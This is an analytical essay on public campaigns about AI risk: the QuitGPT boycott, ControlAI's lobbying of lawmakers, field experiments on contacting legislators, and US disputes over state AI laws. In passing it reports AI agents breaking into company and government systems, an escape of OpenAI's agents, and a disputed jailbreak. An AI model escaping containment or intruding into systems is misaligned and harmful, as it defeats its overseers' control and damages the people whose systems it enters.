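The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, an early supporter of QuitGPT, thinks it has the features of a successful boycott. In The Guardian's *Quit ChatGPT*, he argues that the great boycotts worked because they asked for something small that anyone could do. He cites the campaigns against Nestlé in 1977 and the American beer Bud Light in 2023, each of which had one clear target with many alternatives, but he cites no boycotts that failed.

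The sociologist Brayden King included failed boycotts in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), which studied boycotts of American companies reported in newspapers between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to give in when a boycott drew more media attention, particularly if their reputation had already declined. OpenAI's quick change to its contract fits this well, because the campaign had enormous publicity and the company gave way before it could have measured any financial damage. But a company that responds to publicity has an incentive to stop the bad news by conceding as little as possible, and adding a few sentences to a contract is a small concession.

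The publicity a boycott gets is a poor guide to its effect on sales. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2023) examines Goya, an American food brand whose chief executive praised Trump in 2020. Most social media posts called for a boycott, but Goya's sales rose by 22% because Trump's supporters bought more. The increase was gone within three weeks. The same researchers later found that Bud Light, which conservatives boycotted after it worked with a transgender influencer, lost more than a quarter of its sales and had not recovered months later.

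Like Bud Light, ChatGPT has close substitutes, so people who leave have little reason to return. But social pressure to keep up the boycott is weaker, because hardly anyone sees which chatbot a person uses at home, whereas a drinker who orders Bud Light in a bar may have to explain it to his friends. No large group seems to have bought ChatGPT subscriptions to support the Pentagon deal, the way Trump's supporters bought beans, although American downloads of the app rose by 14% on the Friday of the dispute.

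Alberto considers whether a committed minority could start a mass departure. In an experiment that Damon Centola and colleagues published in 2018, groups of 20 people agreed on a convention, and a minority then pushed for a different one. The minority usually failed if it made up less than 25% of the group and succeeded if it reached that share. A quarter of ChatGPT's users at the time of the campaign was 225 million people, ninety times the number QuitGPT claimed. As Alberto admits, the comparison is weak. People follow a convention because others do, but a chatbot works equally well for someone whose friends all use another one. So there may be no tipping point, in which case ChatGPT would lose customers steadily or lose few of them, without a sudden collapse.

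### Whether moving to a rival makes AI safer

The best argument for switching is that it rewards caution. Anthropic gave up a contract worth up to $200 million, which about 830,000 people paying $20 a month would replace in a year. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports that the number of American consumers paying for Claude grew by about 75% between January and mid-May, and kept growing after a jump in March. Combined with Egan and colleagues' figure of 0.5%, that suggests roughly 580,000 additional American subscribers, worth up to $140 million a year. Only some of them can have subscribed because of the refusal, but other executives could still conclude that refusing a dangerous use of AI costs less than they feared.

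Customers' sympathy for an AI company doesn't always depend on safety, however. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to shut down its two most powerful models over a disputed jailbreak (a way to make a model ignore its safety restrictions). The Next Web judged that this clash, too, seemed to have helped Claude with consumers. People may have been rewarding a company for standing up to an unpopular government, even though the argument was about a possible flaw in its own models.

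The argument against switching to Claude is that subscriptions to either company pay for frontier AI. More subscribers give Anthropic more money to train stronger models, and in the message that prompted Marcus's essay, Hubinger admitted that the company does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. They also make Anthropic a stronger competitor to OpenAI, which responded to its difficulties in 2026 with new models and steep price cuts. If a boycott pushes a company to try harder to catch up, it could speed up the race that the boycotters fear. Anthropic is also no longer a small challenger. By the third quarter its revenue was $17 billion to OpenAI's $10 billion, although Anthropic counts some sales through partners that OpenAI would leave out.

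Someone who wants to avoid paying for frontier AI could use one of the smaller, privacy-focused services that QuitGPT also recommends, such as Lumo or Confer. Doing so supports the AI race less than paying Google or Anthropic does, but it doesn't reward either company for behaving well.

When a free user quits ChatGPT, OpenAI could end up either better or worse off financially, though for most free users the effect is probably tiny. The company had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, and it saves some money when she leaves because it no longer pays for the computing power to answer her questions. But it also can't show her advertisements, train on new conversations with her or count her in the user numbers it shows investors, and she won't become a paying customer later.

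Businesses matter more, and their share of OpenAI's revenue is growing. Consumers provided about 75% of that revenue in 2024 and 60% at the start of 2026, according to Egan and colleagues. By the third quarter, the consumer share was about half, as 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Consumers provide only about 20% of Anthropic's revenue.

Many consumers can influence these larger contracts, though, as employees, students or members. At the University of Edinburgh, one QuitGPT supporter collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract worth over a million dollars a year, about what 4,200 people pay for $20-a-month plans. If the university agreed, each signature would have removed about as much revenue as eight cancelled subscriptions. Even with a one in four chance of success, signing would remove about twice as much revenue on average as cancelling one subscription,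 and people can do both.

### What customers can learn about safety

A customer who understood AI risk well would still have trouble choosing between companies. She can find out which uses of its models a company publicly refuses to allow, which laws it supports, where its executives' political donations go, and what it publishes about the tests of each new model. But she can't see its unreleased models, the tests it decided not to run, or the staff warnings that managers overruled.

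Companies can be hard to compare even when they explain themselves, as in the Pentagon dispute. OpenAI claimed its contract had more safeguards than Anthropic's because OpenAI's models would run only in the cloud, behind its own safety filters, with its own engineers involved. Anthropic had argued that the terms the Pentagon offered it would not uphold its limits. Both companies had a commercial interest in their version, and OpenAI published only extracts from its contract. A customer could reasonably have trusted the company that had given up money for its position, but she could not have checked which contract had stronger safeguards. She might also have been surprised to learn that Anthropic was willing to keep working with the military within its limits.

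Customers can punish the wrong behaviour. If people had left Anthropic because Hubinger said publicly that AI might kill everyone, other companies would have had a reason to keep their researchers quiet, and the public would have learned less about the danger.

Boycotters can reduce this problem by asking for something they can verify. Anyone can check public records to see whether an executive has stopped giving to a super PAC, but nobody outside the Pentagon can confirm that it never uses a model for surveillance. A campaign about frontier risks could demand that independent auditors publish a report on each new model, because any customer can notice when a report is missing.

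## Writing to representatives: ControlAI's campaign and what field experiments show

A customer who wants independent audits of AI models can also ask her member of parliament to require them. Writing takes about as long as cancelling a subscription and costs nothing. ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, runs the largest organised effort to get people to write about existential risk. It says it had helped people send more than 195,000 messages to their elected officials by mid-2026. More than 125 British lawmakers support its campaign, but most seem to have signed up because ControlAI's staff went to see them, not because voters wrote.

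### How the campaign works

ControlAI pays the makers of popular online videos to cover superintelligence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel had drawn just over 8,000 views since the start of 2025, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. Anyone who becomes worried can send a ready-made message to a representative through a form on ControlAI's website. According to *Make your voice heard on AI Safety*, a guide for German and EU residents, this takes three minutes.

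ControlAI's staff write to lawmakers, offer each a private briefing, and ask them to sign a public statement. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 first briefings that García Martínez gave in Britain between September 2024 and February 2026, nearly all to parliamentarians in person. The British statement cites scientists and company heads who want the world to make reducing the risk of extinction a priority, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Staff and MPs who saw it early on told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

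They were wrong, which is surprising because extinction came last in both the British and the American message tests. Perhaps a briefing works better than a slogan because the listener can ask questions and hear what to do next. One parliamentarian stopped García Martínez halfway through a briefing to ask what he or she could do about the problem, and García Martínez now brings up practical steps much earlier. Lawmakers who agree to meet about superintelligence are also probably more open to the subject than most.

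The statement is accurate about the experts but leaves out how much they disagree. García Martínez goes further and treats it as settled that nobody can develop superintelligence safely. A lawmaker who had heard only ControlAI's case would know more about the danger than most colleagues but might not know that many AI researchers think extinction is unlikely.

ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* reports that the group has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany. One employee runs the Canadian campaign. Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, reports that he has briefed over 135 of Canada's roughly 430 lawmakers, and that more than 40 publicly support the campaign's statement. The Canadian statement is stronger than the British one because it asks for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence,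 according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*.

### What followed in Parliament

British parliamentarians soon raised the subject themselves. During debates in December 2025, some MPs called for a prohibition. In January 2026, peers discussed the threat in two House of Lords debates, one of them about an international moratorium, and pressed ministers on whether they would consider a ban. In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a supporter of the campaign, proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency.

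On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that it would make developing superintelligence a crime, restrict work that leads towards it, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government declined. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support, so this one has little chance of passing.

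The Welsh MP Ben Lake, another supporter of the campaign, secured a debate for 19 November. It was to be the first on regulating advanced AI in the main chamber of the House of Commons, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026).

The most important development may be an addition to the cybersecurity bill that ministers themselves proposed in October. It would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, and penalise companies that refuse. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that Parliament had almost no time to examine the clause, and that British users already wait longer than Americans for some new models.

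Sobel had asked for emergency powers in the same bill seven months earlier, so the campaign may have helped give ministers the idea. But AI agents had broken into companies and government systems in the meantime, and that alone could explain the clause. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a Commons committee report that lists gaps in Britain's safeguards, cites these incidents as damaging public trust. It is easier to credit the campaign with the debates, which its supporters led, and with Sobel's bill, which its staff helped write.

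Even a complete success in Britain would have a limited effect on the risk. Google DeepMind is based in London, so a ban would bind one important developer, but Google could move the work to California. Sobel's bill would therefore matter mainly as a step towards an international agreement.

### Emails and briefings compared

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza, is the best attempt to separate the effect of constituents' messages from that of the briefings. It is a friendly source, and discloses that its writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that ControlAI commented on a draft.

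By 5 May 2026 the British statement had 125 signatories: 93 in Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and just under half of the lawmakers it met who weren't already supporters then signed. Its British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails, to which lgonza attributes about five to ten signatures. That is one signature per 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with about one per two meetings.

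Emailing compares better with professional lobbying when both are measured in hours. At three minutes each, 1,000 to 2,000 emails take 50 to 100 hours to write. About three employees worked on the British campaign for 16 months, or roughly 7,700 hours in total. If their work produced the other 115 to 120 signatures, each took about 65 hours. So an hour of writing emails may have achieved nearly as much as an hour of professional lobbying. Both figures are rough, and the staff also spent some of their hours advising on debates and amendments.

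The estimate of five to ten signatures covers only the direct effect of the emails. García Martínez believes the emails also made the issue more prominent, which made MPs more willing to accept a meeting. She found the first ten supporters the hardest to win. After 40 or 50, supporters began to introduce her to their colleagues and the campaign spread faster. But constituents were also writing more by then, so we can't tell from the dates whether the emails or the introductions made it spread faster.

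A comparison with the United States suggests that the number of messages alone makes little difference. If ControlAI's subscribers sent most of the British messages, each of Britain's 650 MPs received about 15, while Americans sent about 185,000, or nearly 350 for each of the 535 members of Congress. Yet ControlAI advertises no list of American supporters to match its British and Canadian ones. This is only weak evidence that the emails don't work, because ControlAI began briefing Congress later and may have asked members of Congress for something other than a signature.

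Mass letter-writing has worked in Britain on another subject. From 2005, about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs in support of the Big Ask, Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law. Nearly two-thirds of MPs signed a parliamentary motion in favour, and the Climate Change Act passed in 2008. Friends of the Earth had well over a hundred staff and a hundred allied organisations, and the public already broadly accepted climate change. The campaign also eventually had the government's cooperation, which Sobel lacks.

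ControlAI could test whether its emails lead MPs to sign. It has about 50,000 British subscribers, an average of 77 per constituency. If it asked subscribers in a randomly chosen half of constituencies to write to their MPs before the rest, any extra signatures from MPs in that half would be due to the emails.

### Experiments on contacting legislators

Political scientists have already run trials like this in American states. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) describes one that Bergan ran in Michigan with Rick Cole. In 2011, a coalition of health and school groups wanted the state to pass a bill requiring every public school to adopt an anti-bullying policy. Bergan and Cole randomly assigned legislators to receive either no calls about the bill or about 22, 33 or 65 calls.

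A consulting firm phoned constituents of the chosen legislators, described the bill, and asked whether they would urge their legislator to support it. It put those who agreed straight through. On the final vote, legislators in the groups assigned calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill than those assigned none.

The number of calls made no detectable difference. If anything, 65 calls worked less well than 22, though *Writing your representatives* notes that the trial was too small to tell. A few calls may be enough to show a state legislator that voters care about a bill, because most bills get few calls.

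Bergan had earlier tested emails in a campaign to ban workplace smoking in New Hampshire. He randomly assigned which legislators would receive emails from constituents, and estimated that the emails raised support on the critical votes by 20 percentage points. Legislators received only about three emails each. But New Hampshire's lower house has 400 members for a population of about 1.4 million, so each represents around 3,500 people. Three emails there come from a larger share of voters than they would almost anywhere else.

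These effects could make a single call valuable when the vote is expected to be close. Suppose 22 calls give one member of Michigan's 110-seat House a 12% chance of changing sides, and the forecast for the bill is an even split, with a standard deviation of 10 votes. The chance that one vote decides the result is then about 0.4 ÷ 10, or 4%. Multiplying 12% by 4% and dividing by 22 gives each call about a 1 in 4,600 chance of changing the law. If the bill is expected to fall 30 votes short, each call's chance drops to about 1 in 400,000.

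A letter about AI would probably have less effect. Bullying was a minor issue in the news, and the parties had not taken firm positions on it. Bergan presumes that contact has a smaller effect on famous or divisive bills. In Britain, a Labour MP who votes for Sobel's bill must also defy her own government.

The pressure in Michigan was also one-sided, since the firm connected only people who had agreed to support the bill. An opposing campaign could have arranged just as many calls against it. The AI industry already has better access to policymakers. From October 2024 through December 2025, British ministers had at least 530 meetings with AI companies or their allies and about one with ControlAI, by lgonza's count.

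Later experiments have been less encouraging, although they tested lobbyists rather than ordinary constituents. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments in two state legislatures. In the first, a disabled veteran who campaigned for other veterans briefed legislators in their offices on randomly chosen bills, while a member of the legislature's staff gave the same information to other legislators. In the other three, lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators about funding and asked them to post their support on Twitter.

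| Contact | What the researchers measured | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| About three emails from constituents, New Hampshire | Votes on smoke-free workplaces | 20 points more support |
| 22 to 65 calls from constituents, Michigan | Final vote on a bullying bill | 11–12 points more support |
| Briefing by a citizen advocate | Sponsorship of veterans' bills | None detected |
| Same briefing by legislative staff | Sponsorship of veterans' bills | 4 points more support |
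| Lobbyists' emails, three trials | Tweets in support | None detected |

Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators use information but are wary of it when it comes from lobbyists. They also cite a 2020 experiment by Yan in which calls from constituents may have had some effect but calls from an interest group's staff had none.

ControlAI's briefings are more like the veteran's than like a constituent's call. It still seems safe to say that they produced most of the signatures, because hardly any MP would have signed a statement on superintelligence without being asked. The experiments instead raise doubt about whether the signatories will vote differently when a bill comes before them.

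### Information and pressure

Voters who contact a politician can change her mind by threatening her seat, but also by telling her something she didn't know. American policymakers misjudge their voters on other subjects besides clean energy. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, asked about a hundred senior congressional staff to estimate support in their employers' districts or states for five policies, such as background checks for gun buyers and limits on carbon emissions. Most guessed badly, especially those whose offices relied more on conservative and business groups.

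A politician who wants to follow her voters should change her vote when someone corrects such a mistake. Butler and Nickerson tested this in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011). Before a special session of New Mexico's legislature in 2008, they surveyed more than 10,000 residents about a spending proposal and sent a random half of the 70 state House members the results from their districts. Members who received the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Nobody had threatened them or asked them to do anything, so the information alone seems to have changed their votes.

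A later, much larger effort failed. Kalla and Porter (2021), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 legislators to look at a website showing their constituents' opinions. Only 11% did, and those who looked became no better at judging what their constituents thought. Legislators in New Mexico may have used the results they were given because those results arrived just before a vote on the proposal they covered.

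Letters are a worse guide to public opinion than a survey because the people who write them are self-selected. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) states that more than 30,000 people had contacted lawmakers through the organization's tools by January 2026. That is fewer than one in ten thousand inhabitants of the two countries, and a lawmaker can't tell from their emails what the others think. She does learn that some of her voters care enough to write, which a survey doesn't show well. A local group could send its representative the results of a proper survey of the constituency shortly before a vote on AI, and then have a few residents follow up with their own letters.

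### Form letters, calls and meetings

In surveys by the Congressional Management Foundation, which advises congressional offices, staff have consistently rated personal messages from constituents above copies of a campaign's message. These ratings are self-reported, and staff have a reason to encourage messages they can learn from. Still, the ratings make sense, because an office can group 500 copies of an email and answer them all with the same reply. ControlAI offers a template, but its *Ways to take action* advises people to name the action they want, mention a coming vote and explain why the issue matters where they live.

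A letter about AI could do this in a few sentences. A nurse might describe bad advice a chatbot gave one of her patients, then ask whether her MP will vote to let the government test new models before release. A general statement about the benefits of AI wouldn't answer her question.

Calls are harder to ignore because somebody has to pick up the phone. A former congressional staff member, quoted in Hot Air's *Here's why you should call, not email, your legislators* (2016), recalled that a large number of calls could bring the office to a halt. When her branch in Utah received many calls, she contacted the Washington office to agree on a response, and sometimes the politician then made a public statement. Such a statement may only restate the politician's existing position.

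Meetings take the most effort and give a voter the best chance to answer objections. British MPs hold regular sessions, called surgeries, where any constituent can raise a problem. A meeting may still achieve little. The veteran met 22 of the 24 state legislators assigned to him and had no measurable effect on them. In Germany and the EU, people can also post a question on the website Abgeordnetenwatch, where everyone can see whether the representative has answered, so one good question there could replace many private emails.

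AI may soon make written messages less valuable. In an experiment for *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation*, Kreps and Kriner (2023) sent more than 7,000 American state legislators about 32,000 emails, some written by people and the rest by GPT-3, an early language model. The reply rate for GPT-3's emails was less than two percentage points lower. The emails went out in 2020, and current models write far more convincingly.

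A personal letter impresses a representative's staff partly because it took someone time to write. Once anybody can produce a thousand different letters in a minute, staff can no longer infer that a thousand people cared. They may respond by discounting all written messages, including those from people who spent an evening on them, or by checking that each sender exists and lives in the district. In-person visits would keep their value longest, because AI can already imitate a voice on the phone. If supporters of a campaign about AI risk used chatbots to write their letters, they could lead staff to distrust letters sooner.

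### Petitions and the Statement on Superintelligence

Signing a petition takes even less effort than sending a form letter. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon. By 2026 more than 136,000 people had signed.

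That is a small number for a worldwide appeal, and about a seventeenth of what the nuclear freeze campaign collected in the United States alone. The variety of the signatories was more impressive than their number, because it made the idea harder to dismiss as belonging to one party. Politicians have since taken up the demand. With his bill, Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). But the Statement is only one of many things that could have influenced him, and neither the American nor the British government has adopted its demand.

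Nobody was obliged to reply to the Statement, but the British government must respond to any petition on the country's official petitions website that gets 10,000 signatures, and Parliament considers those with 100,000 for debate. A petition there on superintelligence, open until September 2026, had 63 signatures in June. ControlAI's British mailing list is large enough that it could have supplied the 10,000 signatures five times over.

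## Public pressure and lawmaking: the dispute over state AI laws

A long fight over legislation tests the influence of public opinion better than a petition does, because a government can reply to a petition without changing any law. Since 2025, the United States has had such a fight over whether states may regulate AI. The White House and much of the AI industry want the federal government to preempt state rules. Congress has refused so far, but it hasn't passed strong rules for frontier AI either, and the two best-known state laws are weaker than their sponsors wanted.

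### The laws at stake

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on the safety of frontier models, so states have written their own. California has enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). California's main law on catastrophic risk is SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit such risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state and may not punish employees who warn of dangers.

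A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, after much of the industry campaigned against it. An early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Lobbying was only one reason for the gentler approach. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener drew on their report, which stressed transparency.

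New York's RAISE Act changed even more. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul for the next six months. She signed the bill in December only after its sponsors agreed to drop the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and bring most of the text into line with California's. The sponsors kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days, and gained a new state office to oversee developers.

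The loss of the ban matters more than the lower fines, though the fines got attention, because a company has much less to fear from a fine it can easily pay than from being unable to release its model. With revenue of $10 billion a quarter, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes, so less than seven hours of revenue would have covered even the original $30 million fine.

Other states have followed a similar course. Levy (2026) reports in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that governors vetoed or derailed broad bills as too hard on the industry, and that legislators came back with narrower ones.

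### How the Senate came to vote 99–1

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill by a single vote. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without offering federal rules in their place. Hardly anyone outside the field was following this. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted against the bill if she had.

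In the polls that covered the issue, opinion leaned heavily toward regulation. In a YouGov survey for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposed the moratorium, voters were against it by about three to one. The Pew Research Center had reported in April that 58% of Americans worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI, and 21% that it would do too much. In a Gallup survey that spring, 80% wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. These answers are limited evidence of opinion on the moratorium, because most people had not heard of it. They would probably have responded more favorably to a question about "one national standard instead of fifty."

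In the Senate, the Republican Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. At the end of June he agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws that protect children and artists. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium altogether. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July.

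The opposition was smaller than that margin suggests. Even Cruz voted to remove his own proposal, because by then it was lost and nobody wanted to be on record defending it. If all 47 members on the Democratic side voted for removal, only four of the 53 Republicans had to join them. The puzzle is why those few turned against a clause that their president and a powerful industry wanted.

Voters probably had little direct influence on the outcome. The next congressional elections were 16 months away, and few people could have named the clause. But senators could easily imagine the advertisements a future opponent might run against them, so public opinion made it safer to oppose the clause.

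State officials had a stronger and more direct influence. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress opposing the moratorium, and so did 17 Republican governors. They were defending their own powers as well as their residents. A Republican senator would also find a letter from her party's governor much harder to dismiss than one from a campaign group.

Pressure from child-safety groups and musicians best explains Blackburn's decision to abandon her deal. Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 against unauthorised AI imitations of a singer's voice, and campaigners warned that the deal's exemptions were too weak to protect it. She said she could not support language that might leave children and creators exposed. She also announced a run for governor that August, which gave her a personal reason to protect states' powers. If she had kept to the deal, a five-year moratorium might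 well have passed.

That autumn, House leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill, but gave up in December after many of the same state officials and groups objected. One senator's change of heart can't explain both defeats. The best explanation is that organised groups with members or offices in every state opposed preemption and found enough Republicans willing to act against it.

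### From a ban on state laws to federal rules

On 11 December 2025, days after the attempt through the defence bill failed, Trump signed an executive order. It told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and other agencies to withhold some federal funds from states that kept them. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the order's effect depended on the courts and on how badly states needed the money. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. Senators Chris Murphy and Brian Schatz introduced a bill to repeal the order. By then, according to Murphy's office in *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*, the administration had renewed its call for Congress to preempt state laws. Levy writes that by June 2026 states were increasingly doing what Trump had warned them against.

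During 2026, sponsors of preemption in Congress began to offer federal rules in exchange for overriding state AI laws, and then proposed taking less power from the states.

| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Federal rules offered | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, May 2025 | No enforcement of most for ten years | None | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Cruz–Blackburn deal, June 2025 | Five years, with exemptions | None | Collapsed within days |
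| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and withheld funds | None | States went on legislating |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Three-year ban on rules for developing models | Safety rules for frontier developers | Sponsors rewrote it |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | One national standard for transparency, audits and reporting of catastrophic risk | Audits, incident reports, risk plans | Not law by the November election |
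| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | States may go further | Safety rules, penalties, emergency powers | Sponsors still drafting |

The June draft, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, pleased few people. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called it a disaster that "Big Tech is celebrating", but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry groups opposed it too. LawAI, which studies AI law, considered it the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but thought Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

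Even specialists disagreed about which laws the draft would override. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, listed a Californian law on disclosing training data and part of another on labelling AI-made images, audio and video. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), from the law firm DLA Piper, said the draft's wording could also cover three state laws on frontier developers.

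Obernolte and Trahan took comments for seven weeks, narrowed the preemption of state laws, and introduced the bill on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) quotes another sponsor, Scott Peters, thanking researchers, experts and civil society advocates, but not voters, for improving it. Sponsors cited the escape of OpenAI's agents that week as a reason to act, but the text was already largely written. The escape did influence Suhas Subramanyam, also a sponsor, who wanted to add rules on keeping models contained (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

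Eleven AI bills cleared committees over the summer, but by mid-September none had reached the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month's alarm about extinction did prompt Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, to press for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Two weeks later, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar said their separate talks on AI safety were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

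The November election changed the prospects more than any of these efforts had. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 has to start again, and Democrats will then control both houses. Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster, which the minority can use to block a vote. Hashim points out that Democrats, with 56 seats, would need only four Republicans. He expects a stronger law early in 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models and less preemption than the FRONTIER Act.

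One candidate for that role is the SAFE AI Act, which Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy outlined on 19 November. It would give the government emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

### Quiet and noisy politics

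The political scientist Pepper Culpepper offers one explanation for this history. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan decided whether to allow hostile takeovers. Managers usually got the rules they wanted because few voters cared about the subject. Politicians had nothing to gain from learning about it, so they relied on the managers' expertise and left the details to working groups that business dominated. On subjects that voters followed closely, such as executives' pay, that expertise gave managers much less influence.

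AI policy in Washington began quietly. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) criticise Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader in 2023, for doing much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors that year. Later events mostly fit Culpepper's theory. As AI became more prominent, the proposals in Congress required less of the states and more of the companies. The industry got its best result on the RAISE Act in private negotiations with one governor.

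The Senate vote of July 2025 fits Culpepper's account less well, because the industry lost while the issue was still obscure. The managers Culpepper studied faced little organised opposition, but the AI industry faced attorneys general, governors and children's groups who also knew the subject and had access to senators. The industry was also divided, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had publicly called a ten-year ban too blunt. Business can therefore lose on an obscure issue if other organised groups oppose it.

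In a later article, Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen (2020) argue that technology companies also draw power from customers who like their products and resent interference with them. A law that visibly worsened chatbots could therefore turn some of the public against regulation.

### Whether average opinion counts at all

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page are more pessimistic. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) they took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in federal policy, and checked whether each change happened within four years. They estimated how far the outcome depended on the views of people with average incomes, the views of the affluent (the top tenth), and the positions of major interest groups. Their result is roughly:

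chance of adoption = constant + 0.03 × average citizens + 0.76 × affluent citizens + 0.56 × interest groups

Each kind of support runs from 0, the lowest in the data, to 1, the highest. Moving affluent support from 0 to 1 raises the predicted probability by 76 percentage points if the other two stay the same. For average citizens the increase is 3 points, which could easily be chance.

Critics object that average and affluent citizens usually want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence. Omar Bashir (2015) showed with simulations that this method can miss real influence by average citizens. Peter Enns (2015) argued that average citizens still get much of what they want if the affluent want it too. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) reanalyzed the same data and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed,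 the affluent got their way 53% of the time and average citizens 47%.

Gilens and Page replied that the affluent do much better when the two groups disagree strongly, and that getting a policy because richer people also want it is luck, not influence. They have a point about influence, but someone who wants safer AI may not mind whose opinion produced the law. The original model also explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so much depends on factors it leaves out.

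Conflict between rich and poor doesn't seem to be the obstacle on AI. In a Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails. Even if the other 9% were all in the richest fifth, more than half of that fifth would still want them. The remaining possible obstacle is interest groups, which also have a large effect in Gilens and Page's model and are on both sides of this issue.

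Another of their findings may matter more here. Even when about 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time, because the American system makes any change difficult. The public got the outcome it wanted in July 2025, but that outcome kept the law as it was, which is easier than changing it. Congress has since passed neither preemption nor strong safety rules, as one would expect in a system that favours the status quo. Stopping a bad bill is therefore weak evidence that voters could get a good one passed.

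### What better understanding would add

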